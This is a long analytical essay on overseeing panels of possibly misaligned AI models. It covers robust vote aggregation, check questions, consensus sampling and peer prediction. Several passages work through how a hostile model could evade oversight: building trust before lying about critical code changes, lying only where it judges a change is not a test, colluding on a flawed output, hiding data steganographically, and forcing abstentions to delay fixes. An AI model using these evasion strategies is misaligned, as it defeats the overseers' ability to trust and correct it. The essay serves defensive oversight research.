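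The most important assumption here, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that the voters' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose two of five reviewers are right 90% of the time and err independently. The other three are copies of a model that is right 70% of the time, and they always give the same verdict, so they win every majority vote. If the method starts from the majority verdicts, step 2 estimates the copies' accuracy at 100%. It estimates each better reviewer's accuracy at only 66%, which is how often that reviewer agrees with the copies (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Further rounds change nothing, so the method settles on answers that are right 70% of the time and assigns them complete confidence.

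Real models are less extreme, but Kohli found that this method lowered his panel's accuracy on one dataset, and no reweighting restored the missing independence. The correlations also may not reveal the problem. Hossain and colleagues kept the votes of ten judges fixed but reversed the correct answers on a fifth of the examples, choosing ones where judges with a shared bias had voted for the original correct answer. The majority became less reliable, but the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the panel appeared more independent.

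Having some trusted answers helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 of them to choose between simple majority, a 75% majority and two rules that account for judges failing together. Their procedure chose simple majority on each of eight collections of factual claims. It is a safeguard against picking a bad rule, which is how they present it.

### Why reports alone cannot identify the honest models

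Suppose half of all changes have a flaw. Three reviewers are honest and right 90% of the time, and two liars reverse whatever they find. If the three were liars and the two were honest, and the flawed changes were sound and the sound ones flawed, the overseer would receive exactly the same reports. No calculation on those reports can therefore show whether the majority is honest or lying, however many changes the models review.

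Knowing how common flaws are breaks this symmetry. If only 10% of changes have a flaw, the overseer can reject the version in which 90% do. But liars have a better strategy, which *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes for online ratings. Dishonest raters can rate exactly as honest ones would, but with the items shuffled. In the code example, three colluding reviewers could pick 100 sound changes out of 1,000 and treat them as flawed, with the usual number of misses and false alarms. The overseer would see a group of three and a group of two, both internally consistent and both flagging a plausible number of changes.

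An overseer who takes a majority vote is assuming that the larger group is honest, but the reports provide no support for that assumption. The overseer needs evidence from outside the reports to decide which group to trust, and Steinhardt and colleagues use a small number of the overseer's own ratings.

### A short list of answers and a few checks

Even if most sources are bad, an overseer can often narrow the possibilities to a few. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) covers the case where only a fraction α of the data is genuine and the rest may come from an adversary. Its method, list-decodable learning, produces a list of roughly 1/α answers instead of a single answer, and guarantees that at least one is close to right if the genuine data meets certain conditions.

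Suppose 100 models estimate how many user accounts a flaw would expose, and the overseer trusts only that 30 of them are honest, without knowing which. The honest ones say about 5,000, while 40 others say none and 30 say about 100. The median is 100 and the mean is about 1,530, both far too low. The overseer can instead list the estimate from each separate group of at least 30 models that roughly agree. There can be at most three such groups among 100 models, so the list has at most three estimates, and the honest one is among them whatever the other models say. A dishonest model can shift the honest group's estimate only a little, because a report far from the honest ones would put it in a different group.

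The overseer then needs only enough verified data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified examples needed to grow with the logarithm of the list's length. For instance, if each check eliminated half of the remaining wrong candidates, ten checks would be enough for a list of about a thousand.

This doesn't help with a single verdict, because the overseer learns nothing from a list that contains both "flawed" and "clean". It helps when the overseer compares whole records. Steinhardt and colleagues group raters whose rankings of many items agree, check each large group against a few ratings of their own, and keep the best group. The number of items the overseer has to rate doesn't grow with the number of raters, but it roughly quadruples each time the overseer halves the acceptable error.

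The guarantee holds even if the dishonest raters collude and know exactly how the honest ones behave. However, it requires many raters and assumes that the honest ones err independently, and five models are far too few for it to apply directly. It also covers only average quality, so a group of reviewers that lies about one change in 1,000 would pass.

### Discarding the extremes

Without a long record, the overseer has to decide from one set of reports. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study how to combine reports when up to k of n experts are adversaries, who know the truth and everyone's reports and can collude. The honest experts' errors may be correlated in any way. A rule's regret is its extra error compared with an ideal rule that uses only the honest reports and is built with exact knowledge of how they relate to the truth. Guo and Kong work out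 the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If error is measured as the absolute difference between the rule's answer and the truth, the best rule is to discard the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. With k = 1, if three of five reviewers raise an alarm and two report "clean", the rule discards one of each and averages the remaining two alarms and one "clean", giving a two-thirds probability of a flaw. With k = 2, only the middle report remains, so the rule is a majority vote.

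This rule is best only if the share of adversaries is below a limit, which depends on how common flaws are and how accurate the honest experts are. With the figures used for the code reviewers, Guo and Kong's formula gives a limit of 26%, which allows one misaligned model in five but not two. Above the limit, the best rule in the worst case is to ignore the reports. With two adversaries, the overseer does better by passing every change unread, which is wrong 10% of the time.

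That strange advice comes from treating a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad. Clean changes are nine times as common as flawed ones, so if a missed flaw is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two groups count equally in total. The limit then rises to 43%, and a majority vote is again the best rule with two adversaries.

The overseer also has to guess k. With the original figures, a correct guess of one adversary gives a worst-case regret of 8.7%. An overseer who expects none and simply averages the five reports faces 25%. If there are no adversaries and the overseer wrongly expects one, the regret is 8.1% instead of 6.5%, so it is much safer to guess too high. (These figures come from working out each case directly. The formula that Guo and Kong print for a wrong guess seems to have a sign reversed, since it can give a negative regret.)

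Adding more models doesn't help in this worst case, because only the share of adversaries matters. The honest models' errors may be so correlated that extra honest models contribute nothing. Guo and Kong also show that if the overseer uses squared error and doesn't know how accurate the honest experts are or how common each answer is, no rule can beat always answering 50%.

Their experiment gave more encouraging results. They trained 100 image classifiers on different samples of the same image collection and added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority. Majority vote and a randomised version of their rule were both right about 96% of the time, while a single classifier trained on all the images reached about 98%. When the adversaries were few and answered at random, plain averaging beat the rule designed for the worst case. The adversaries were easy to outvote because the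 honest classifiers all had the same design and high accuracy.

### An adviser that is honest until a lie pays

All these methods learn about a model from its behaviour on many cases and assume that it will behave similarly on the next one. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a situation in which this assumption fails. Someone must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. An adviser with bad motives then has a reason to give accurate and valuable information for a while, to build trust and exploit it later.

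To see how long a hostile reviewer might wait before lying, suppose it finds one flaw per round. Hiding a flaw is worth 1 to the reviewer for 98% of flaws and 100 for the other 2%, which are in critical code. If the reviewer hides a flaw, the overseer always finds out afterwards and removes the reviewer. There is also a 1% chance after each round that the overseer replaces the reviewer for unrelated reasons.

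Let V be what the reviewer can expect to gain if it lies only about critical flaws. It has a 2% chance of gaining 100 in this round, and otherwise it continues with probability 0.99:

V = 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.99 × V

which gives a V of about 67. Staying in use for another round is therefore worth 0.99 × 67, or about 66. That is far more than the 1 it could gain by lying about a routine flaw, but less than the 100 it could gain from a critical one. It therefore reports routine flaws truthfully and lies about the first critical one. On average, it gives about 33 truthful reports before it lies or the overseer replaces it for unrelated reasons.

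Those truthful reports are not evidence that the reviewer is loyal, because a hostile reviewer and a sound one would have made the same reports. An overseer who started with a 10% probability that the reviewer was hostile should still think it is 10%. But a rule that weights models by their record has been giving the reviewer more and more influence over the critical decision. The model doesn't need memory to follow this strategy, because it only has to lie whenever a flaw looks valuable enough.

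The model lies sooner if it doesn't expect to be in use for long. If the chance of replacement after each round were above about two thirds, it would gain more by lying about even a routine flaw than by waiting. Frequent rotation could therefore expose some hostile models through lies that do little harm, though it would also discard good models. A simpler response is to concentrate human review on critical changes, where a hostile model would gain most from lying, and to give a model's record on routine changes little weight when judging its reports on critical ones.

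### How many check questions it takes

A check question is one whose answer the overseer already knows. For code reviewers, it could be a change with a planted flaw, mixed at random with real ones. If a model conceals a share q of the flaws it finds, and finds every planted flaw, the probability that n checks catch it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A 95% chance of catching it requires n to be about 3/q. But sound reviewers also miss some flaws, 20% in the running example, so one false "clean" is weak evidence that a model is lying. The overseer then has to detect a miss rate slightly above 20%. The last column below allows a 5% chance of missing a lying model and a 5% chance of accusing a sound one.

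| Share of flaws the model conceals | Checks needed if sound models never miss | Checks needed if sound models miss 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 300 |
| 1% | 299 | about 27,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 2.7 million |

If the planted flaws are all obvious, the number moves back towards the middle column. But a misaligned model may well report obvious flaws truthfully, since other reviewers would report them anyway.

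The calculation also assumes that the model treats checks like real changes. If it recognises 90% of the checks and is honest on those, the overseer needs about ten times as many. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough, as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem. Even a model that often can't tell checks from real changes can avoid being caught by lying only about changes it is sure are real, though it would miss many chances to lie.

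How well models can tell tests from real use seems to depend on the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, models could barely distinguish standard coding tests from real use, but two of them could recognize tests for sabotage. Checks that look like everyday work are therefore probably more useful than elaborate scenarios that offer a model an obvious temptation, although those scenarios are closer to the cases that worry the overseer.

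The overseer can use real changes as checks and choose them after the reports arrive, so that nothing in a change reveals to the model that it is a check. Steinhardt and colleagues similarly collect their own ratings last, so that dishonest raters cannot adapt to them. The difficulty is the work of establishing whether each chosen change really has a flaw. If auditors examine 5% of changes at random and find half of the hidden flaws in them, they catch any given lie 2.5% of the time, and a model would tell 40 lies on average before they caught one. That is adequate against a model that lies often, but against one that is waiting for a single critical change, the auditors have to examine the critical changes instead of relying on random selection.

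### Companies that test each other's models

A developer's tests of its own models are weak in one obvious way, because the same people choose the training and the tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, partly with AI agents that conducted the conversations, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. The favourable finding is more credible because a company has little reason to flatter a competitor.

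Exchanging tests can reveal a weakness that one company's own tests miss. It doesn't help much if both companies' tests miss the same weakness, or if a model detects that it is being tested, whichever company wrote the test.

Using another company's model as the judge has a similar limit. Hossain and colleagues compared judges from three companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers with a known better answer. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three judges alone.

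In 2026, companies also used models to supervise other models in daily work, as with Anthropic's code reviewers and OpenAI's automated investigators. Outside verification was narrower, such as the UK institute's tests for sabotage and METR's investigation after the attack on Hugging Face. These outside checks can uncover bad behaviour that a company missed, but they don't measure how often a given model reports truthfully when it would gain by lying and believes nobody will check. An overseer would need that figure to weight the model's reports reliably.

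## Acting only where several models overlap

Weighting the models requires evidence about which of them are honest. An overseer without such evidence can choose to act only on outputs that several models were reasonably likely to produce. Kalai and colleagues developed a rule for this called consensus sampling. If no output has enough support, the rule abstains, giving no answer and leaving the work to a person.

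So far, the five models have judged code that another model wrote. Consensus sampling is mainly useful when the models produce the work themselves, so suppose the overseer now asks each of them to write the change.

### Harms that inspection cannot find

Inspection can miss both weaknesses planted in code and hidden messages. A misaligned model could leak a password using steganography, which hides a message in ordinary text or images. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that some hidden messages are impossible to detect from the output alone, and that others are impossible to remove without changing the output's meaning. A more capable AI reviewer would face the same limits.

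The probabilities behind an output can still expose the harm. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. A model that chooses its words to encode a password will have given that exact text a much higher probability than honest models would. In a talk on his and his colleagues' work, Adam Kalai pointed out that people can't judge their own output this way, since nobody can look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat.

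Requiring support from several models means losing good outputs that only one model would produce. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a model that stands out as brilliant may also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST adopted and that later turned out to contain a secret back door.

### How the rule works

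The overseer has k models and chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the models the overseer assumes are safe, without needing to know which ones. The other, R, is the maximum number of attempts. The rule then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and release the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
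4. If the output is not released, discard it and start again. After R failed attempts, abstain.

If all the models give the output similar probabilities, the ratio is close to 1. If at least s of them give it a probability near 0, the ratio is close to 0 unless the others do too.

Suppose there are three models and three possible outputs, a, b and u, and only u is unsafe. The overseer sets s to 2.

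| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of release once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
| b | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 68% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

Each attempt draws and releases *a* with probability 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20, and *b* with probability 0.25. The other 55% of attempts fail, so the rule abstains with probability 0.55^*R*, or about 5% when *R* is 5. It never releases *u*, whereas an overseer who picked a model at random and used its output would get *u* a third of the time.

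### Why the guarantee holds

A model's risk is its probability of producing an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues prove that

risk of the rule ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models

On each attempt, the probability of drawing an output y is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. Once drawn, y is released with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of those probabilities divided by the average of all k. Each attempt therefore draws and releases y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest. This is at most the average probability that any s models give to y, including the safest s. Summing over all unsafe outputs, the chance that an attempt releases something unsafe is at most the average risk of the safest s models. Since there are at most R attempts, the total risk is at most R times that average.

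This holds for every prompt and every possible set of unsafe outputs, so the overseer never has to define what counts as unsafe. If models 1 and 2 each gave u a probability of 0.001, five attempts would release u about 0.2% of the time, within the bound of 0.5%.

The guarantee is of little use when even the safe models are fairly risky. Kalai suggested that attackers might succeed in getting today's models to misbehave about 5% of the time, and a bound of ten times that would be useless. But an aligned model should almost never hide a password in its output by accident, so ten times that risk is still small. Kalai and colleagues also expect the rule to work better against back doors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. An attacker would have to plant the same back door in more than k − s models. By contrast, one cleverly worded request can often get many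 models to misbehave.

Consensus sampling is a poor choice for simple verdicts. Suppose the five models are again reviewing code, two of them conceal every flaw, and the sound ones make their usual errors at random on each run. With s = 3 and one attempt, the rule returns "clean" for 20% of flawed changes and "flawed" for 5% of clean ones. This is better than a majority vote, which would miss 49% of the flaws. But an overseer who stopped every change that at least two models flagged would do better on both counts, missing 10% of flaws and stopping 2.3% of clean changes. Consensus sampling only keeps the panel's risk close to that of its safest members, whereas counting votes can also cancel their random errors. However, consensus sampling also works on programs, texts and images, where counting votes may be impossible because no two outputs are identical.

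### The trade-off between safety and abstention

Let Z be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which is 0.45 in the example. The rule abstains with probability (1 − Z) to the power R. Results in the appendix of Kalai and colleagues also imply a more precise figure for the risk. In the worst case, it is the average risk of the safest s models multiplied by

(1 − probability of abstaining) / Z

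If the models agree often, further attempts add little risk, since the multiple can never exceed 1/Z. If they rarely agree, the overseer has to accept either frequent abstention or a much weaker guarantee.

| Z | Attempts needed to keep abstention to about 5% | Risk in the worst case, as a multiple of the safest models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 95 |
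| 0.001 | 2,995 | 950 |

Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule does better in the worst case. Any rule that abstains less often on the same models must have a higher worst-case multiple.

The value of Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. To measure the overlap, take the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output, and add these up. For models 1 and 2, this is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. If more than half of the models are safe, then

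probability of abstaining ≤ (1 − overlap/s)^R

This holds because fewer than s models are misaligned, so the s smallest probabilities for any output must include at least one from a safe model. Their average is therefore at least the lowest safe probability divided by s. In the example, 0.9/2 is 0.45, so the bound is exact. Kalai and colleagues also give a stronger version that counts only the k − s + 1 safe models that overlap most. If four of five models are safe, only two of the four need to overlap.

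Without a safe majority, the misaligned models can make the rule always abstain by giving every good output a probability of zero. Lowering s keeps the safety guarantee against more misaligned models, but it also lets fewer of them block every output. With five models and s = 3, two misaligned models can neither break the guarantee nor force the rule to abstain every time. With s = 1, the guarantee holds against four misaligned models, but any one of them can block every output.

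### How much a hidden message can carry

The same reasoning limits how much information misaligned models can smuggle out. Kalai and colleagues show that the rule behaves exactly as if the safe models had written R outputs and the misaligned models had then either picked one or made the rule abstain. A choice among these R + 1 options can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

With R = 4, the models can leak at most 2.3 bits per answer. A 20-digit card number takes 67 bits, so they would need at least 29 answers to leak it.

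### The experiments

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images from tokens. They wrote 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and used three sources of images for each. Two were ordinary runs of Janus. The third used a published steganography method to hide a made-up card number in its images. Its images looked normal, but the researchers could decode the number from all 150 of them. They set s to 2.

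| Attempts allowed (R) | Abstained | Released an image with a hidden number | Abstention the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The last column follows from the set-up, in which the two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete and Z was 0.5. When R is 4, the rule should therefore still abstain on about one prompt in 16, and the fact that it didn't seems to be luck. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe images extends to 12%.

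Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, not a test against the best possible attacks. The third source was easy to catch because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and all others 0. The experiment also avoided the main practical difficulty, finding separately trained models that overlap.

A second experiment used strings of 64 random bits. One safe source tossed a fair coin for each bit, the other used a coin that came up 1 on 52% of tosses, and the unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits. Very short secrets often got through, because a random string contains a given one-bit secret half the time. The rule suppressed longer secrets much more strongly.

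### Overlap in long outputs

Overlap can shrink quickly as outputs get longer. With the same two coins, the two safe sources overlap by about 87% at 64 bits, about 11% at 6,400 bits, and less than one in a million at 64,000 bits. Long programs and documents involve many small choices, so two honest models that differ slightly on each may give almost no probability to each other's work. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2023) that found very little overlap between language models, even when the training methods were identical.

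Real models may do somewhat better than the coins, because a good model adapts to the text so far. If the first half of a document uses a certain style of punctuation, a model that normally punctuates differently will probably still follow that style. Overlap is also easier for short, tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula.

Developers could also design models to overlap more. For example, several large models could give short hints to one small model that writes the answer, and then check the result. Kalai and colleagues suggest using a model too weak to plant sophisticated flaws. But models overlap most when they are alike, and similar models are more likely to share a cause of misalignment. Five copies of one model would almost never abstain, but if that model were misaligned, the guarantee would be worthless. An overseer therefore needs models that differ in whatever makes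 them misaligned but agree on how to write ordinary code, and nobody has shown how to build such a set.

### When the guarantee does not apply

The guarantee assumes that at least s models are safe, an assumption Kalai and colleagues acknowledge they cannot justify. If the overseer sets s to 3 but three of the five models are misaligned, the outcome depends on whether those three collude. Suppose they all give probability 1 to the same flawed program, and the other two models never write it. The three smallest probabilities for this program are 0, 0 and 1, so each attempt has a one-in-three chance of releasing it. Every good program gets probability 0 from the three colluding models, so the rule never releases one. With five attempts, the rule releases the flawed program 87% of the time and otherwise abstains.

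If the three misaligned models instead choose three different flawed programs, each program gets four zeros, and the rule always abstains. To get a flawed program past the rule, misaligned models therefore have to agree on nearly the same output. That is harder than agreeing on the verdict "clean", which is an obvious focal point. But copies of one model could easily agree, because they would tend to plant the same flaw in the same way.

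Risk also accumulates over repeated use. If the safest models each have a one-in-a-million risk per request and R is 5, the bound on the total risk over 10,000 requests is 5%. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend the rule to agents that take many connected actions. The rule can't help with harms that no single output contains, such as a gradual bias across thousands of hiring decisions.

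The overseer also needs the probability that each model gives to each output. Companies often sell access to a model without providing these probabilities. For models that reason before they answer, the probabilities are hard to calculate because an enormous number of chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

The guarantee fails if the overseer accepts a model's own claims about its probabilities. Suppose model 3 produces u but reports a probability of one in a billion for it, the same probability the honest models assign. The ratio is then 1, and the rule releases u every time it picks model 3. The image experiment avoided this problem because the researchers knew the secret key and used the third source's true probabilities. If they had calculated those probabilities from Janus alone, all three sources would have looked identical and the rule would have released hidden numbers.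 An overseer therefore has to run the models and draw the outputs directly, which may rule out a panel of models from competing companies.

### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and that misaligned models can reduce a good output's chance of release by giving it a very low probability. Its alternative, reliable consensus sampling, makes the same R attempts but keeps a list of the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it takes up to s outputs that came closest to release. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, and it returns the output with the largest sum.

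Ignoring the lowest probabilities stops misaligned models from vetoing a good output at this stage. But a misaligned model can also control the highest probabilities, by giving an unsafe output a probability of 1. In the example with a, b and u, the new rule returns u about 1.7% of the time when R is 5. The original rule never returns u and abstains 5% of the time, so the new rule turns about a third of those abstentions into unsafe outputs. When R is 1, there is only one rejected output to return, so the new rule is no better than picking a model at random and returns u a third of the time.

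The new risk bound shows what has changed. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), the preprint, gives it as

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that the final step returns something unsafe. Cui and colleagues argue that the added term becomes negligible as R grows. That is reasonable if Z is large, since for Z = 0.45 and R = 20 the first factor is less than one in 100,000. But if Z is one in a million, as it could be for long text, the factor is still 99.9% after 1,000 attempts. It is exactly 1 if the models have no outputs in common.

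Reliable consensus sampling therefore needs a stronger assumption than the original rule. When overlap is poor, consensus sampling becomes less useful but stays safe, whereas reliable consensus sampling also loses its safety guarantee.

The preprint reports that the new rule's "safe rate" was about four times as high when fewer than half of the models were unsafe. This rate is the share of requests that end with an output from a safe model, so an abstention counts as a failure. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share that end with an output from an unsafe model.

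| | Original: safe model | Original: unsafe model | Original: abstains | New: safe model | New: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The new rule used an unsafe model's output more often in every case, and about twice as often in two of them. An overseer who can pass the difficult requests to a person would probably prefer the original rule. An overseer who needs an answer every time has some reason to prefer the new one, because a larger share of its answers came from safe models (83% compared with 72% when fewer than half of the models were unsafe).

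However, these figures record which model produced the output, not whether it was harmful. The original rule may release a misaligned model's output because honest models would have written the same thing, but the experiment still counts that output as unsafe. The experiment also simulated the unsafe models by altering probabilities taken from small Qwen models.

Cui and colleagues also suggest that if an output later proves unsafe, the overseer can stop giving similar tasks to the model that assigned that output the highest probability. This identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy in their tests, but it only works for harms that are eventually discovered. For models whose probabilities are unavailable, they suggest asking each model to score every candidate output. A misaligned model can report any score, so this would lose the protection that true probabilities provide.

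### Asking a person when the models disagree

An earlier proposal uses disagreement to decide when to consult a person, and learns from the person's answers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a program that imitates someone's choices. It starts with many candidate models of that person, some of which might predict correctly until a moment when a wrong prediction does damage. At each step, the program works as follows:

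1. Weight each model by how well it has predicted the person's past choices.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep those with at least a fraction α of the combined weight of themselves and every model ranked above them.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Use the remaining probability to ask the person, who then chooses the action.

If the program keeps only models 1 and 2 from the example, the lowest probabilities are 0.4 for a and 0.5 for b, so it asks the person 10% of the time. If it also keeps model 3, all the lowest probabilities are zero and it always asks. A single step is equivalent to one attempt of consensus sampling with s = 1, except that the program asks the person instead of abstaining. But once the person chooses a or b, the program can discard model 3, which gave both zero probability. On a fixed panel, a misaligned model can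 keep causing abstentions indefinitely.

As long as the correct model of the person is among those kept, the program never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the person would. The chance that the correct model always stays in the set is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000, that chance is at least 99%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that any event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the program in charge. Unlike the guarantee for consensus sampling, this one covers a whole sequence of actions and their consequences. But it is much weaker numerically, because its bound falls only very slowly as the event becomes less likely for the person.

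The program asks the person less often over time, but the proven limit on the number of questions is too high to be useful in practice. With two possible actions and the values of w and α above, the theorem allows up to about 4 × 10²⁰ steps on which the program is at least 50% likely to ask.

The program did far better in a toy example, imitating a travel agent who describes suitable restaurants for three demanding clients. It chose among about half a million models and asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps. Only three eighths of the steps involved a client and required a decision, and the program asked a question on about 4% of those. Clients would quit if their recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none did in 20 runs. However, the true model of the agent was always among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic,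 and it is as hard to justify as the assumption that s models on a panel are safe.

In a discussion of Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Paul Christiano argued that the number of questions could be enormous. Suppose only one of N models of the person is correct, and the wrong ones take turns disagreeing, so there is some disagreement on each of N decisions. The program then has to ask about all N, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a realistic model of a person might be less than 1 in 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

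Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations, so each early answer would eliminate a large share of them. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that uses this. It adds up the weight of the surviving models supporting each of two possible answers, and asks the person only if neither side leads by more than the total weight malign models could have. If malign models start with 1% of the weight and the correct model with 0.1%, the program would need to ask roughly 17 questions. About seven would eliminate most of the ordinary wrong models, and about ten, the ratio of the malign models' weight to the correct model's, would be needed for the rest.

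Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for a person who always makes the same choice in the same situation, but he thought the ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected it to be small. He thought a treacherous model should be more complex than an honest one, and so start with less weight, because it has to work out the right answer and also decide when to lie. Christiano replied that a program is not always more complex than its parts, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. They did not resolve this, and the resources the approach needs depend heavily on who is right.

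Consensus sampling doesn't have to weigh an enormous number of candidates, because its panel is a few existing models. It can also produce work beyond any person's ability, whereas an imitator of a person is limited to what that person would do. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the person chooses the action themselves rather than approving a model's proposal. Similarly, if a panel abstains on a change to the login system, a programmer should write the change from scratch, because choosing the best-looking of the rejected versions would again depend on finding a flaw by inspection.

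Both approaches also assume that waiting is safe. Kosoy noted this assumption in her sketch, and Christiano asked whether all the aligned systems might stop to ask at the same time. If the change is an urgent fix for a flaw that attackers are already using, misaligned models that can force an abstention can do harm just by delaying the fix. Before relying on a rule that allows abstention, the overseer should therefore have a programmer ready to write such fixes.

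## Rewarding honest reports: peer prediction and debate

The rules so far limit the damage that false reports can do. An overseer who trains the models, or chooses which ones to keep, can also make false reports less common by rewarding honest ones. But the overseer can't check most reports against the truth, so peer prediction and debate use one model's report to test another's.

### How peer prediction scores a report

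Peer prediction is a method for getting honest answers in crowdsourcing, which Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted to language models. A model earns a score for how much its report helps a third party, the predictor, to predict what another model reported. If the scored model is the source and the other is the target, the score is

log P(target's report, given source's report) − log P(target's report)

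Each model takes both roles in turn, and its final score is the average of its scores as a source. The predictor can be a small language model that reads the question and works out both probabilities, and nobody needs to know the right answer.

Suppose two sound reviewers, with the error rates used so far, read the same change to the program. The second reports "flawed" 12.5% of the time, but this rises to 53% if the first reported "flawed". When both report "flawed", the first therefore scores log(0.53/0.125), or 1.44 with natural logarithms. When both report "clean", it scores only 0.06, because that outcome was likely anyway. When they differ, it scores −0.62.

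When one reviewer has found a flaw, the other has a 53% chance of flagging the change. Reporting the flaw therefore brings an average reward of 0.53 × 1.44 − 0.47 × 0.62, or 0.47. The other averages are calculated the same way.

| What the reviewer found | Average score for reporting "flawed" | Average score for reporting "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 0.47 | −0.30 |
| No flaw | −0.48 | 0.02 |

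Honesty is rewarded in both cases, and sound reviewers score about 0.075 per report on average. A model that always reports "clean" scores zero once the predictor has learned this pattern, because its reports no longer help predict anything.

### What the theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every model is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can raise its expected score by changing only its own reports. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score, because the average score of honest models equals the mutual information between their answers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one answer reduces the uncertainty about the other, and a model that distorts or withholds its answer can only lower it.

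Other equilibria can yield equally high scores, though. If all the reviewers swapped the words "flawed" and "clean" and the predictor accounted for the swap, they would get the same scores, so the overseer still needs a few cases with known answers.

The theorem assumes that the models and the predictor share prior beliefs about how the answers are related, and that each model chooses its report using only its own answer. It covers only the case where one model changes its reports alone, so it gives no guarantee against collusion. The models must also respond to the score. Training makes them do so, but a deployed model that wants the program to have the flaw may not care about its score, just as it may not care about leniency for exposing others.

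A second theorem drops the assumption of shared beliefs and instead requires a large and varied set of models and predictors. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning a model can gain only a little by lying. In the example above, the theorem's formula requires more than 900 reviewers and as many predictors to keep that gain below 0.1 with 95% confidence. Even then, the possible gain would exceed the 0.075 that an honest reviewer earns on average. With five reviewers, the evidence for peer prediction therefore has to come from experiments.

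### Experiments with deceptive models

For their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B and told one copy to answer deceptively. The predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 covering 85 subjects. The researchers first made a model less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

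In tests without further training, AI judges did worse than chance at separating honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the predictor, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness more than a capable juror who can work out the answer alone, so honest testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more harm. The same pattern appeared with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, which is more realistic than an instruction to deceive. Across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, larger models tended to earn higher scores.

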